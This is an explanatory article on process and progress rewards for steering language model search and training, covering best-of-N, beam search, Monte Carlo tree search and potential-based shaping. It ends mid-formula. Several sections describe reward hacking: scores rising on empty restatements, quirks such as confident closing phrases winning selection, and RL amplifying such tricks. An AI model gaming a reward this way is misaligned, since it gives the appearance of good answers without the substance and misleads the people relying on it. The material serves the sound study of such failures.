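# Progress rewards and per-step rewards for guiding language model search, and how each can be gamed

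## How a reward score steers a language model's search

A language model can use extra computation on a hard question by writing several candidate answers, or several continuations of one answer, and keeping the better ones. The choice usually depends on a reward score, a number that a program or a second trained model assigns to a piece of text. Researchers use these scores to guide search in mathematics, programming and writing that has to cite its sources, and many use the same scores to train the model. A score may rate only the latest step, or it may measure the progress of the whole partial answer since the question, but either kind can rise without the answers improving.

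### The search tree

The language model that writes the steps is the policy. Suppose the question is: pens come in packs of 12, a pack costs 3 euros, what do 60 pens cost? The policy samples its text from a probability distribution, so repeated attempts give different first steps. Three of them might be:

- A: "60 ÷ 12 = 5, so we need 5 packs."
- B: "One pen costs 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25 euros."
- C: "60 × 3 = 180."

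The root of the tree holds only the question. Each first step adds a node below the root, and a node holds the question and all the steps written so far. If the policy continues A with "5 × 3 = 15, so 15 euros", that adds another node, and the line from the root through A to this finished answer is a path. B can also lead to 15. C uses the price of a pack as the price of a pen, so it will end in 180 unless a later step corrects the error.

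*Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that adding a given sentence to a given text always produces the same longer text. The only uncertainty is in what the policy writes next and how good the result is. Even with only ten plausible steps at each of ten points, the tree has ten billion paths, so a search can visit only a tiny fraction of them and needs a score to decide which ones.

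### Best-of-N, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search

Best-of-N sampling makes the least use of the tree. The policy writes N complete answers independently, a scorer rates each one, and the procedure returns the answer with the highest score. A common variant adds up the scores of all answers that agree on the final result and returns the result with the highest total. If three answers reach 15 with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, and one reaches 180 with a score of 0.8, plain best-of-N returns 180, while the weighted variant returns 15 because its total is 1.3.

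Beam search applies the score before the answers are complete. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested a version in which the policy writes N first steps, the search keeps the N/M with the highest scores, and the policy writes M continuations of each, which brings the number back to N. With N = 6 and M = 2, six first steps shrink to three and grow to six again. The cycle repeats until the answers end or the search reaches a limit, which was 40 rounds in the paper's experiments. The search never returns to a branch it has dropped, so a step that happens to score low in the first round is lost. *Lookahead search* is meant to make the early scores more reliable. The policy runs up to k steps ahead and the search uses the score at the end of that run, which takes N × (k + 1) samples instead of N. Another variant, diverse verifier tree search, divides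 the budget among N/M subtrees and runs beam search separately in each. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) describes its purpose as keeping the candidates varied.

Monte Carlo tree search can return to a branch it has neglected. Its origin is in computer Go, where the search has to allow for an opponent's replies; the version for language models has only one player. It repeats a round of four phases:

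1. Selection: starting at the root, the search moves to the child node with the highest selection value, and goes on doing so until it reaches a node with no children.
2. Expansion: the policy writes one or more next steps from there, which become new nodes.
3. Simulation: a new node receives a reward r. Either the policy completes the answer and a checker grades it, or a trained model scores the partial answer directly.
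4. Backpropagation: for every node on the path back to the root, the search adds 1 to the visit count N and r to the running total W.

The usual selection value is the UCT formula (upper confidence bounds applied to trees):

$$\text{UCT}(n) = \frac{W(n)}{N(n)} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\text{parent of } n)}{N(n)}}$$

The first term is the average reward so far. The second is an exploration bonus, which shrinks as the node itself collects visits and grows slowly as its siblings collect them. The constant c sets the balance between the two. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) uses c = √2, about 1.414, and treats the value of an unvisited node as infinite, so that every node gets at least one try. Suppose that after ten rounds the pen problem stands as follows, with that value of c:

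| Node | Visits | Total reward | Average | Bonus | UCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4.2 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 1.58 |
| B | 3 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 2.25 |

The search visits C next, although it is the worst branch so far, because one visit provides little evidence. If the second visit brings a reward of 0, C's score falls to 1.60 and the search visits B in the following round. With c = 0.5, the search would have chosen A instead of C. Many language model systems also multiply the bonus by the probability that the policy gives to the step, so unlikely continuations get fewer visits. The Go program AlphaGo made this rule popular.

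Snell and colleagues argue that random exploration helps mainly while a system is still learning which positions are good, and matters less once its scorer is trained and fixed. They therefore used lookahead search to represent Monte Carlo methods.

### Outcome rewards and process reward models

An outcome reward scores only finished answers. Where a reference answer or a set of software tests exists, a program can supply the score. If the reference answer is 15, for example, 15 passes and 180 fails. Elsewhere, developers train an outcome reward model on many graded answers to predict whether a new one is correct. A known flaw of grading by the final result is that a solution that reaches 15 by bad reasoning counts as a success. Beam search also cannot use an outcome reward until the answers are complete, but Monte Carlo tree search can if its simulation phase runs to the end of the answer.

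A process reward model takes the question, the earlier steps and the newest step, and outputs a score for the partial answer. Beam search can use this score directly. Best-of-N needs one score per complete answer, so it needs a rule for combining the step scores, and the choice of rule can change which answer wins. Suppose one answer has step scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, and another scores 0.7 on all three steps. The product favours the first answer (0.41 against 0.34), as does the last score, but the minimum favours the second. The two 2023 projects described next used the product and the minimum, and Snell and colleagues found that the last score worked best with their model.

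To train a process reward model, developers need labels for individual steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) got these from human labellers, who marked the steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. They produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. The team deliberately showed them solutions that the current scorer rated highly despite a wrong final answer. On 500 held-out problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems for high-school students, best-of-N with the resulting model solved 78.2%, against 72.4% with an outcome reward model. The two models were trained on different data, so the gap can't be attributed to step labels alone. Step labels also did better in a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of model on the same solutions.

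Labels of this kind are expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) generated them automatically. A "completer" model finishes the solution eight times from a given step, and a program counts how many completions are correct. The soft label is the fraction that are correct. The hard label is 1 if at least one is correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose seven of eight completions from node A reach 15, and one of eight from node C does because it happens to correct the error. The soft labels are 0.875 and 0.125, but both hard labels are 1. The team nevertheless trained on hard labels, which fitted more easily into standard language model training.

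By 2024 it was clear that step labels made for one model do not always work well for another. Snell and colleagues first trained a scorer for Google's PaLM 2 on OpenAI's human labels, and found that even best-of-N could easily exploit it. They suspected a mismatch between the GPT-4 solutions in the dataset and PaLM 2's own, and switched to counting completions from PaLM 2. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some developers now take step labels from formal verification software, while others combine methods, asking human labellers only about the steps on which the automatic signal is uncertain.

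Human labels record whether a step is correct, while completion counts estimate the chance that a particular completer will finish correctly from that point. A correct but useless step, such as "there are 60 pens", may leave that chance unchanged. Progress rewards are based on the step gain, which is the change in that chance from one step to the next.

### Reward hacking by selection and by training

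Reward hacking, or gaming, means raising the score without achieving what its designers wanted it to measure. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the proxy reward, which the system can compute, from the true reward, which is the quality people care about. Hacking occurs when, beyond some threshold, stronger optimization keeps raising the expected proxy reward while the expected true reward falls.

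This can happen without any change to the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Suppose one in a hundred of a policy's answers is worthless but has a quirk, such as a confident closing phrase, that earns it the top score. Such an answer appears in about 4% of pools when N = 4 and 63% when N = 100, and best-of-N returns one whenever one is present. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Their theorem covers best-of-N and a family of related methods, and under its assumptions the true reward has at most one turning point as optimization increases. They present hacking as inevitable, but the theorem allows four outcomes: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, or decline from the start. Which one occurs depends on how the proxy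 and the true reward are related.

This rise and fall occurs in practice. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it for standard best-of-N, and *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that, in models that choose physical actions, a larger N increasingly favours candidates with over-optimistic scores. Snell and colleagues also saw accuracy drop on easier problems as the beam search budget grew. Some of the solutions their searches found trailed off into repetitive, empty steps, and others were only one or two steps long.

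Training is the other route to reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the scorer rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. Wei and colleagues distinguish search from training by how long the effect lasts, because a search discards its scores when the question is finished, whereas training builds them into the model and so into every later answer. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that as training changes the policy, it produces text further and further from the scorer's training data, where the scores are extrapolations. Some developers combine the two routes by training models on the paths that a search selected.

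The two routes are likely to behave differently because best-of-N can make any particular answer at most N times as likely as before, while reinforcement learning has no such limit. A trick that the policy produces once in a million samples has at most a 16-in-a-million chance of coming out of best-of-16. Beam search is less tightly bound, since it selects again at every step. In reinforcement learning, once the trick has appeared and earned a high score, each update can make it more common. The usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting away from the original model, only slows this down.

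Few studies directly compare best-of-N selection with reinforcement learning, and their results are mixed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared the two by how far each shifted the distribution of answers from its starting point. Reinforcement learning needed a larger shift both to improve the answers and to over-optimize them, but the relation between proxy and true reward was similar for the two methods. That paper scored whole answers, and the methods seem to differ more when the reward scores individual steps. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, conclude from published comparisons that process reward models generally beat outcome reward models at picking out correct answers, but that their benefit in reinforcement learning is still in dispute. They cite one mathematics experiment in which training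 on process rewards alone ended in reward hacking and collapse. In *Math-Shepherd*, however, step scores helped with both methods. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a small model, Mistral-7B, on grade-school problems from 77.9% to 84.1%, and selecting among the trained model's answers raised it to 89.1%.

A result about using a scorer to select samples does not automatically apply to using it for training, or vice versa. Lightman and colleagues kept their policy fixed rather than training it with reinforcement learning, so their 78.2% result is evidence only about selection. Conversely, a scorer that fails when used for training may still be good enough to choose among sixteen samples from a model that was never trained against it.

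## What a score can measure: step quality, chance of success or progress

A process reward model's score for a partial answer may measure how good the latest step is, how likely the path is to end in a correct answer, or how much that likelihood has changed. Papers call all three process rewards, but these scores can rank the same paths differently.

### Four definitions

Let $s_0$ be the root, $a_t$ the step number $t$ on a path, and $s_t$ the node that this step creates. A per-step score rates one step, given the text before it:

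$$q_t = q(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

A scorer trained on human labels, for example, estimates the probability that the step is correct. The value of a node is the chance that the final answer will be correct if a particular model, μ, writes the rest:

$$V^{\mu}(s_t) = \Pr(\text{correct final answer} \mid s_t,\ \mu \text{ completes it})$$

A node's value depends on the completer, because a strong model can often succeed from a node where a weak one nearly always fails. We can drop the superscript as long as the completer stays the same.

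Pan and colleagues say step correctness and value may be orthogonal, so knowing one may tell you little about the other. A valid step can lead into a calculation that is too long for the completer, and an arithmetic slip barely lowers the value if the completer usually catches it. They cite the reward model DuaShepherd, which estimates both separately and did better than value alone.

Researchers disagree about whether to reward a step for its own quality or for its value, meaning the chance of reaching the right answer from there. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues that step rewards should serve the final answer, because a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach it. That is a good argument if only the answer matters. But if someone is going to read or reuse the reasoning, value is a flawed measure, because bad steps still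 score highly when they are likely to lead to the right answer.

The step gain is the change in value that one step makes:

$$g_t = V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

Reinforcement learning researchers call this gain the advantage, and Setlur and colleagues call models that predict it process advantage verifiers. The value of a node is the average of the values one step later, weighted by how often the completer would write each step. The gains of the completer's own steps therefore average zero, and a step with a positive gain is better than the completer's average step from that node.

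Cumulative progress is the change since the question:

$$P_t = V(s_t) - V(s_0)$$

It equals the sum of the step gains along the path:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{t} g_k = (V(s_1) - V(s_0)) + (V(s_2) - V(s_1)) + \dots + (V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})) = V(s_t) - V(s_0)$$

The sum of the gains telescopes: every value between the two ends appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. The total therefore does not depend on how many steps or detours the path took. However, the values cancel only if all the gains are computed from the same set of values. If a model predicts the gains directly, its predictions need not cancel, and small positive errors can add up over a long path.

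### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and a different question from the pen problem. The root has a value of 0.30. Path A rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.55. Path B falls to 0.20 and then rises to 0.40. Path C restates the question ten times and stays at 0.30. A step scorer gives every step on all three paths 0.9 for correctness, which is reasonable for C because a restated question contains no mistake.

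| Path | Values after each step | Sum of step scores | Sum of values | Cumulative progress | Last step gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.55 | 1.8 | 1.15 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.20, 0.40 | 1.8 | 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| C | 0.30, ten times | 9.0 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |

C has the highest total when the step scores are summed. No two-step path could match it, because even two perfect steps would add up to only 2.0. Averaging the scores would remove the reward for length, but all three paths would then tie at 0.9.

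C also gets the highest total if the values themselves are summed. Value works well as a score for the current node but poorly as a reward for each step, because reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards. Setlur and colleagues found that policies trained on a strong prover's values ended up only rephrasing the question.

A ranks first by cumulative progress, and C gets no credit for its ten steps. B ranks first by the gain from the last step, although half of its +0.20 only recovers what it lost in its first step.

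### The two meanings of progress

"Progress" can mean how far the solution has come from the question or how far the latest step moved it. In the example, A ranks higher under the first meaning and B under the second.

Cumulative progress, measured since the question, ranks the nodes in one question's tree exactly as value does, because it subtracts the same root value from every node. With a root value of 0.30, for example, values of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.30 become 0.25, 0.10 and 0. A beam search that switches from value to cumulative progress will therefore keep the same nodes. Switching to cumulative progress can help only if the search previously added up step scores or judged steps in isolation.

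Weighted best-of-N is an exception. Subtracting the root's value from every answer's score lowers the total for a large group of matching answers more than for a small one, so a different answer may win.

The root also matters when comparing paths from different questions, for instance to choose training examples. A path that falls from 0.90 to 0.85 on an easy question has a higher value than one that rises from 0.05 to 0.30 on a hard question, but it has made less progress. Negative cumulative progress means the completer would do better to start again from the question, as is the case after B's first step, where cumulative progress is −0.10. In training, *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the cumulative process rewards of different answers to one prompt at the same step number. It justifies this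 by their common starting point, which again makes the root a shared constant.

Setlur and colleagues have the latest step in mind. Their argument starts from a beam with two nodes and room for two. The policy writes three possible next steps from each node. One of the steps from the more promising node lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while one from the weaker node raises it by 0.20. A search that ranks by value alone keeps the harmful step and drops the weaker node altogether, because value mixes the merit of a step with the merit of the position it started from. They therefore add the latest gain to the value, with a weight α:

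$$\text{score}(s_t) = V(s_t) + \alpha\, g_t$$

In their own version, the value comes from the policy and the gain from a separate prover. The invented example uses a single model for both, so A scores 0.55 − 0.05α and B scores 0.40 + 0.20α. They tie at 0.52 when α = 0.6, and B scores higher than A only above that weight. C scores 0.30 at every weight.

A is the better choice if the values are exact and the policy is about to complete just one of the paths. A will succeed 55% of the time and B 40%, and these figures already include everything the latest step contributed. The gain can be useful while the search is still going on, because the search can keep only a few nodes. If those nodes all descend from one promising node that the scorer has overestimated, the whole beam fails. Setlur and colleagues similarly defend the gain as a way to explore more varied paths. Their searches did better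 when they added the gain to the value than with value alone, but the gain also came from a different prover, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding the latest step.

### Potential-based reward shaping

Reinforcement learning researchers faced a similar problem with reward shaping, which means adding rewards to guide a learner towards a goal it would rarely reach by chance. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

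Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of shaping to the form of the extra reward. Their remedy is to give every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising it is, and to pay only for differences:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards unless $\gamma = 1$.

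Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* show the effect in a small version of the bicycle problem. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If every move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, one move forward and one move back give (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1, so circling forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each position towards the goal, the move back loses the 3 again, and the round trip gives −2, as it did without the bonus. At $\gamma = 1$, shaping adds nothing to the total reward of any loop, because the loop ends at the potential where it began.

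The step gain is a case of this formula, with value as the potential and $\gamma = 1$. Text contains no exact loops, since every step makes the answer longer, but restating the question or making an error and then correcting it comes close. If the value returns to its earlier level, the gains add up to zero. But the correcting step has a positive gain on its own, so an error followed by its correction can still earn a positive reward if the reward counts only the latest gain or ignores losses.

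### Why the best policy stays the same

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaping rewards over an episode of N steps, which for a language model is one complete answer:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^{t} F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^{N}\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The sum again telescopes because shaping removes each added potential "by subtracting it in the very next transition" (*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The starting potential is the same for every answer to a question, so if the final potential is zero, shaping changes every answer's total by the same amount. The policy with the highest expected total before shaping therefore still has the highest afterward.

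The guarantee holds even for a badly wrong potential. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, rely on this in simulated robot tasks when they learn the potential from a small, cheap model's comparisons of pairs of images. They accept that the model's errors may slow learning. A good potential speeds learning up. Klassen points out that the true value of the best policy would be the ideal potential, because the best achievable shaped total from every state is then zero. A mistake then lowers the reward at the step where it occurs, not at the end.

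Sources differ on whether the potential may change during training. *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential and the policy are updated together, and Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, also states the classical result for fixed potentials. Müller and Kudenko, citing work from 2012, say the guarantee still holds when the potential changes over time. These views may be compatible, because the potentials cancel as long as the amount subtracted on leaving a state equals the amount added on entering it. Updating the potential between entering and leaving would break this, as would mixing old and new potentials in one path. Müller and Kudenko avoid such mixtures by recomputing all stored rewards after each update.

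The theorem applies to a policy that maximizes its total reward, but not to a beam search, which discards nodes before the total is known.

### The cost of a zero final potential

Grześ shows with a small example why the final potential matters. One move leads to an end state with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another leads to an end state with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The starting state has a potential of 0. With shaping, the moves are worth 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the move to the worse end state scores higher whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting both final potentials to zero makes the better move score higher again. At γ = 1, giving every end state the same potential also works, even if it isn't zero.

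This has a price. Suppose each of the three invented paths ends with one more step, which states a final answer and takes the potential to zero:

| Path | Gains so far | Shaping reward for the final step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.25 | −0.55 | −0.30 |
| B | +0.10 | −0.40 | −0.30 |
| C | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

The shaping terms for each finished answer add up to minus the root's value, so they can't rank finished answers. Only an outcome reward can, and often there is no reference answer to supply one. This also hurts training. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that, when only reaching the goal is rewarded, every finite attempt that misses it gets the same return. Its method therefore keeps non-zero final potentials, which gives up the guarantee but speeds up learning.

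Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give a condition for checking any process reward. Maximizing the reward is certain to preserve the best outcomes only if, at every point, each action that is best by cumulative process reward is also best by outcome. The condition fails if an action with a worse outcome ties for the highest cumulative process reward. Shaping with a zero final potential meets the condition when added to an outcome reward, but fails on its own because every path then has the same cumulative reward.

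If the final potential stays in the sum, the shaping rewards add up to $\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$ at γ = 1. This total can rank finished answers, but the policy can also increase it by producing answers whose potential is overestimated. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a learned score for reasoning quality as its potential, with zero for the question alone. The sum then equals the learned score of the finished response, so the method doesn't need to score intermediate sentences. The paper presents this as shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged, but Grześ showed that the remaining final term can change it.

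How much this matters depends on the potential. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) deliberately keeps the final potential on failed attempts, as partial credit. It trains on tasks made of sub-problems that the model must solve to reach the answer, and its potential measures how well the text so far matches a reference solution. Such a potential is probably harder to game than one based on a learned estimate of quality, but few questions come with a reference solution.

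Müller and Kudenko keep the goal state's potential at zero, so the final step into the goal receives the goal reward minus the previous state's potential. This would be negative if that potential exceeded the goal reward. With a goal reward of 1, they cap the potential at 0.9, so the final step always receives at least 0.1.

*SHAPE* (2026) gives up strict invariance for another reason, which is that the original objective usually doesn't penalize long answers. Its discount factor γ falls as a segment of reasoning gets longer, so a segment that leaves the potential Φ unchanged receives a penalty of (1 − γ)Φ. With γ = 0.95, each restatement on path C would earn 0.95 × 0.30 − 0.30 = −0.015, and all ten would earn −0.15. The penalty is small when the potential is low, which allows early attempts, and grows as the model becomes more confident.

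### Conditional reward models

Another way to tie a step to its path is to make its score conditional on the steps before it. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a model to estimate $h(t)$, the probability that step $t$ goes wrong given that every earlier step was right. The probability that nothing has gone wrong so far is then a product, and each step's reward is the logarithm of one factor:

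$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} (1 - h(k)), \qquad r_t = \log(1 - h(t))$$

The rewards add up to $\log S(t)$. If every step in the invented example has a 10% chance of going wrong, A and B both score 0.9² = 0.81 and C scores 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, so C falls from first place to last. No step's reward can be above zero, so repeating steps never raises the score, but shorter paths have an advantage because they contain fewer factors below 1.

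Before the last step, $S(t)$ measures whether the path is still sound, not its value. It equals 1 before the first step, however hard the question is, and it can't separate A from B in the example, although their chances of success differ. Zhang and colleagues describe $\log S(t)$ as the log-likelihood of eventually reaching a correct answer, but by their definitions this is true only at the last step.

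The method uses the shaping formula with $\log S$ as the potential, and it keeps the final potential. Without a checker to supply an outcome reward, the model therefore trains entirely on its own estimate of the chance that the answer is correct. The method still performed well in the team's experiments. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, training without a checker brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 43.3%, against 26.6% for the best rival method without one. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gap is five problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the method led by 77.8% to 76.0%.

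The method depends on labels for the first wrong step. Without them, best-of-128 accuracy on MATH500 with a 3-billion-parameter policy fell from 56.6% to 38.2%. Restoring a tenth of the labels raised it to 47.6%.

The method assumes that a path that has gone wrong can no longer reach the correct answer. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, object that current models often notice and repair their mistakes. Their model estimates two probabilities for each step: $b_t$, that it breaks sound reasoning, and $c_t$, that it repairs faulty reasoning. The probability $p_t$ that the reasoning is sound after step $t$ is:

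$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1 - b_t) + (1 - p_{t-1})\,c_t$$

Suppose an error has brought $p$ down to 0.20, and the next step has a repair probability of 0.80 and a break probability of 0.05. The new value of $p$ is 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.83. If the repair probability were fixed at zero, the formula would reduce to the product that Zhang and colleagues use, and the score could never rise above 0.20 again.

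The final answer's correctness also helps to train the estimates for earlier steps, because they all feed into the last $p_t$. This lets Gan and colleagues combine a fifth of the human step labels collected by Lightman and colleagues with cheaper labels for whole answers. Their model beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a widely used process reward model, by 5.6% on average in beam search and by 2.1% in reinforcement learning.

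### Hierarchical reward models

In *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to give credit for repairs by changing only the training data. Their model learns from single steps and from pairs of neighbouring steps merged into one. A neutral or wrong step followed by a correct one makes a positive pair, and a correct step followed by a neutral or wrong one makes a negative pair. Two neutral steps also make a negative pair, which is meant to discourage reasoning that makes no progress. Under these rules, a pair is positive if its second step is correct and negative otherwise.

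The human labels may contain few real repairs to learn from, because the labellers stopped at the first mistake. Much of the credit for recovery probably comes from neutral steps followed by correct ones. During a search, the model still scores one step at a time, so its scores do not telescope, and adding them up would reward length, as adding ordinary step scores does.

In the first experiment, a 72-billion-parameter policy wrote N candidates for each next step and the scorer chose one. With an ordinary process reward model, accuracy fell from 70.0% at N = 2 to 57.7% at N = 24. With the hierarchical model, it rose from 72.2% to 80.0%. These figures are all multiples of one ninetieth, which suggests a test set of about 90 problems, but the gap of about 20 problems at N = 24 is too large to plausibly be chance. The differences were smaller in tests on other problems with a smaller policy,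 N = 512 and automatic training labels. There the hierarchical model scored 73.6% against 68.8% on MATH500, and 92.6% against 91.8% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Wang and colleagues attribute the narrow gap on GSM8K to its short solutions, because a strong policy can usually finish them within three steps and leaves little to repair.

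## How to estimate progress

The value of a partial answer is its probability of leading to a successful one. This probability can't be determined from the text alone, so every progress reward relies on an estimate. The most direct method is to have a model finish the partial answer many times and count the successes. A method that takes less compute is to compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the same text before and after reinforcement learning.

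### Counting successful completions

The direct way to estimate step gain uses the soft labels from *Math-Shepherd*, where a soft label is the fraction of completions that reach the known answer. A prover, the model whose chance of success defines the values, completes the answer n times from the node before the step and n times from the node after it. The estimated step gain is the fraction after the step minus the fraction before it.

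Cumulative progress is measured from the root instead of from the node before the step. In the pen problem, suppose 8 of 16 completions from the root and 11 of 16 from node A reach 15 euros. The estimated values are 0.50 and 0.69, so the estimated gain is 0.19.

That gain may be pure chance. Each completion either succeeds or fails, so the standard error of an estimated value, which is the typical size of its random error, is:

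$$\text{SE}(\hat V) = \sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{n}}$$

With a value near 0.5 and 16 completions, the standard error of each estimate is 0.125. The gain is the difference between two estimates with independent errors, so its standard error is √2 times as large, or about 0.18. A gain of 0.19 is barely more than one standard error above zero.

More completions help slowly, because the error shrinks with the square root of n:

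| Completions per node | Standard error of a value near 0.5 | Standard error of a step gain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.07 |
| 800 | 0.018 | 0.025 |

A ten-step path has eleven nodes, counting the root, so 800 completions per node come to 8,800 for one path. The errors are smaller when the value is close to 0 or 1, but so are the differences between nodes. With a true value of 0.05, for example, all 16 completions fail 44% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0.

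Cumulative progress is easier to measure than the progress made in each step. The intermediate estimates cancel in the sum, along with their errors, so the sum's standard error stays at about 0.18 whether the path has two steps or twenty. If the procedure instead draws fresh completions for both ends of every step, the intermediate estimates don't cancel, and the standard error is about 0.79 after twenty steps.

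Keeping the step with the highest estimate makes the noise worse. Suppose six steps from one node all leave the value at 0.5. If each value is estimated from 16 completions, the highest of the six estimates will average about 0.66, so the search will usually measure progress when there was none.

### Process advantage verifiers

Developers can reduce the noise and the computation by training a model to predict the success rates. Setlur and colleagues did this in late 2024 for their process advantage verifiers. They sampled complete solutions, drew 20 completions from each partial answer along them, and collected more than 300,000 pairs of a partial answer and its success rate for each policy. They then trained a 9-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma 2 family on these pairs. Each measured success rate had a standard error of 0.11 when the true rate was 0.5, but a model trained on many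 similar partial answers can average out much of that noise. At test time, the model scores a new node in one pass and doesn't need the reference answer.

Sampling more seed solutions worked better with a small sampling budget, while sampling more completions per node worked better with a larger one. The team also got better results by finding the "first pit" in a wrong solution, which is the first step after which the estimated success rate was zero. They searched for it from a node with a high value and trained on the nodes up to that step.

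A trained verifier introduces its own errors. Unlike sampling noise, these errors can't be averaged out by scoring the same text repeatedly, because the verifier gives it the same score each time. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that such fitting errors limit their method, and suggest running the completions during search or training instead.

The search ranks steps by the value plus α times the latest step gain, as described earlier. In the paper's notation, this effective reward is:

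$$Q^{\pi}(s_{t-1}, a_t) + \alpha\, A^{\mu}(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

Q is the value of the new node for the policy π, and A is the step gain for the prover μ. Beam search takes both terms from trained models and uses an outcome prediction to choose among the finished answers. Reinforcement learning uses the outcome reward as the first term and adds α times the verifier's gain to the reward for each step.

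In reinforcement learning, the prover has to differ from the policy because the standard algorithm already uses the policy's own gains. The algorithm makes a step more or less likely according to how much better or worse that step is than the policy's average step. If the prover is the policy, the verifier multiplies that signal by 1 + α, which changes the size of the update but not its direction.

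The policy's own gains can still change which nodes a search keeps, because they affect comparisons between steps from different nodes. Setlur and colleagues chose α using trial runs in which the policy served as its own prover, and any α between 0.2 and 0.6 beat using value alone for all three of their policies. This is some evidence that rewarding the latest gain helps even without a second model. But if a policy almost never succeeds, its values and gains are all near zero, and only a different prover can provide a usable signal.

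### How strong the prover should be

A prover gives no information if it fails from every node or succeeds from every node. If the policy merely restates the question, a very strong prover still solves it, so the gain is zero. The gain is also close to zero after a serious mistake, because the strong prover corrects it.

A convenient way to adjust the strength is to use a best-of-K version of the policy, which makes K attempts and succeeds if at least one is correct. This assumes a perfect checker to pick out the correct attempt. If the policy succeeds from a node with probability Q, the prover succeeds with probability:

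$$Q^{\mu} = 1 - (1 - Q)^K$$

The formula needs no new completions, since it converts existing estimates. It shows how K separates some nodes and merges others:

| K | Q = 0.05 | Q = 0.10 | Gap | Q = 0.30 | Q = 0.40 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| 32 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With K = 4, the gap between the two weak nodes triples. With K = 32, the prover almost always succeeds from both of the stronger nodes, so a step from one to the other earns almost no reward. A good K therefore depends on how hard the questions are for the policy.

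However, the conversion can't add information. It magnifies the sampling error in Q along with the gap. The converted value always increases with Q, so the conversion never changes the order of two steps from the same node. A best-of-K prover can therefore affect a search only by changing how steps from different nodes compare.

Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much one small training update improves the policy. In simplified notation, with the step gains of the prover and the policy written as $g^{\mu}$ and $g^{\pi}$, it is:

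$$\text{improvement} \ge C\eta\,\Big(\text{Var}[g^{\mu}] + \mathbb{E}[g^{\mu} g^{\pi}]\Big)$$

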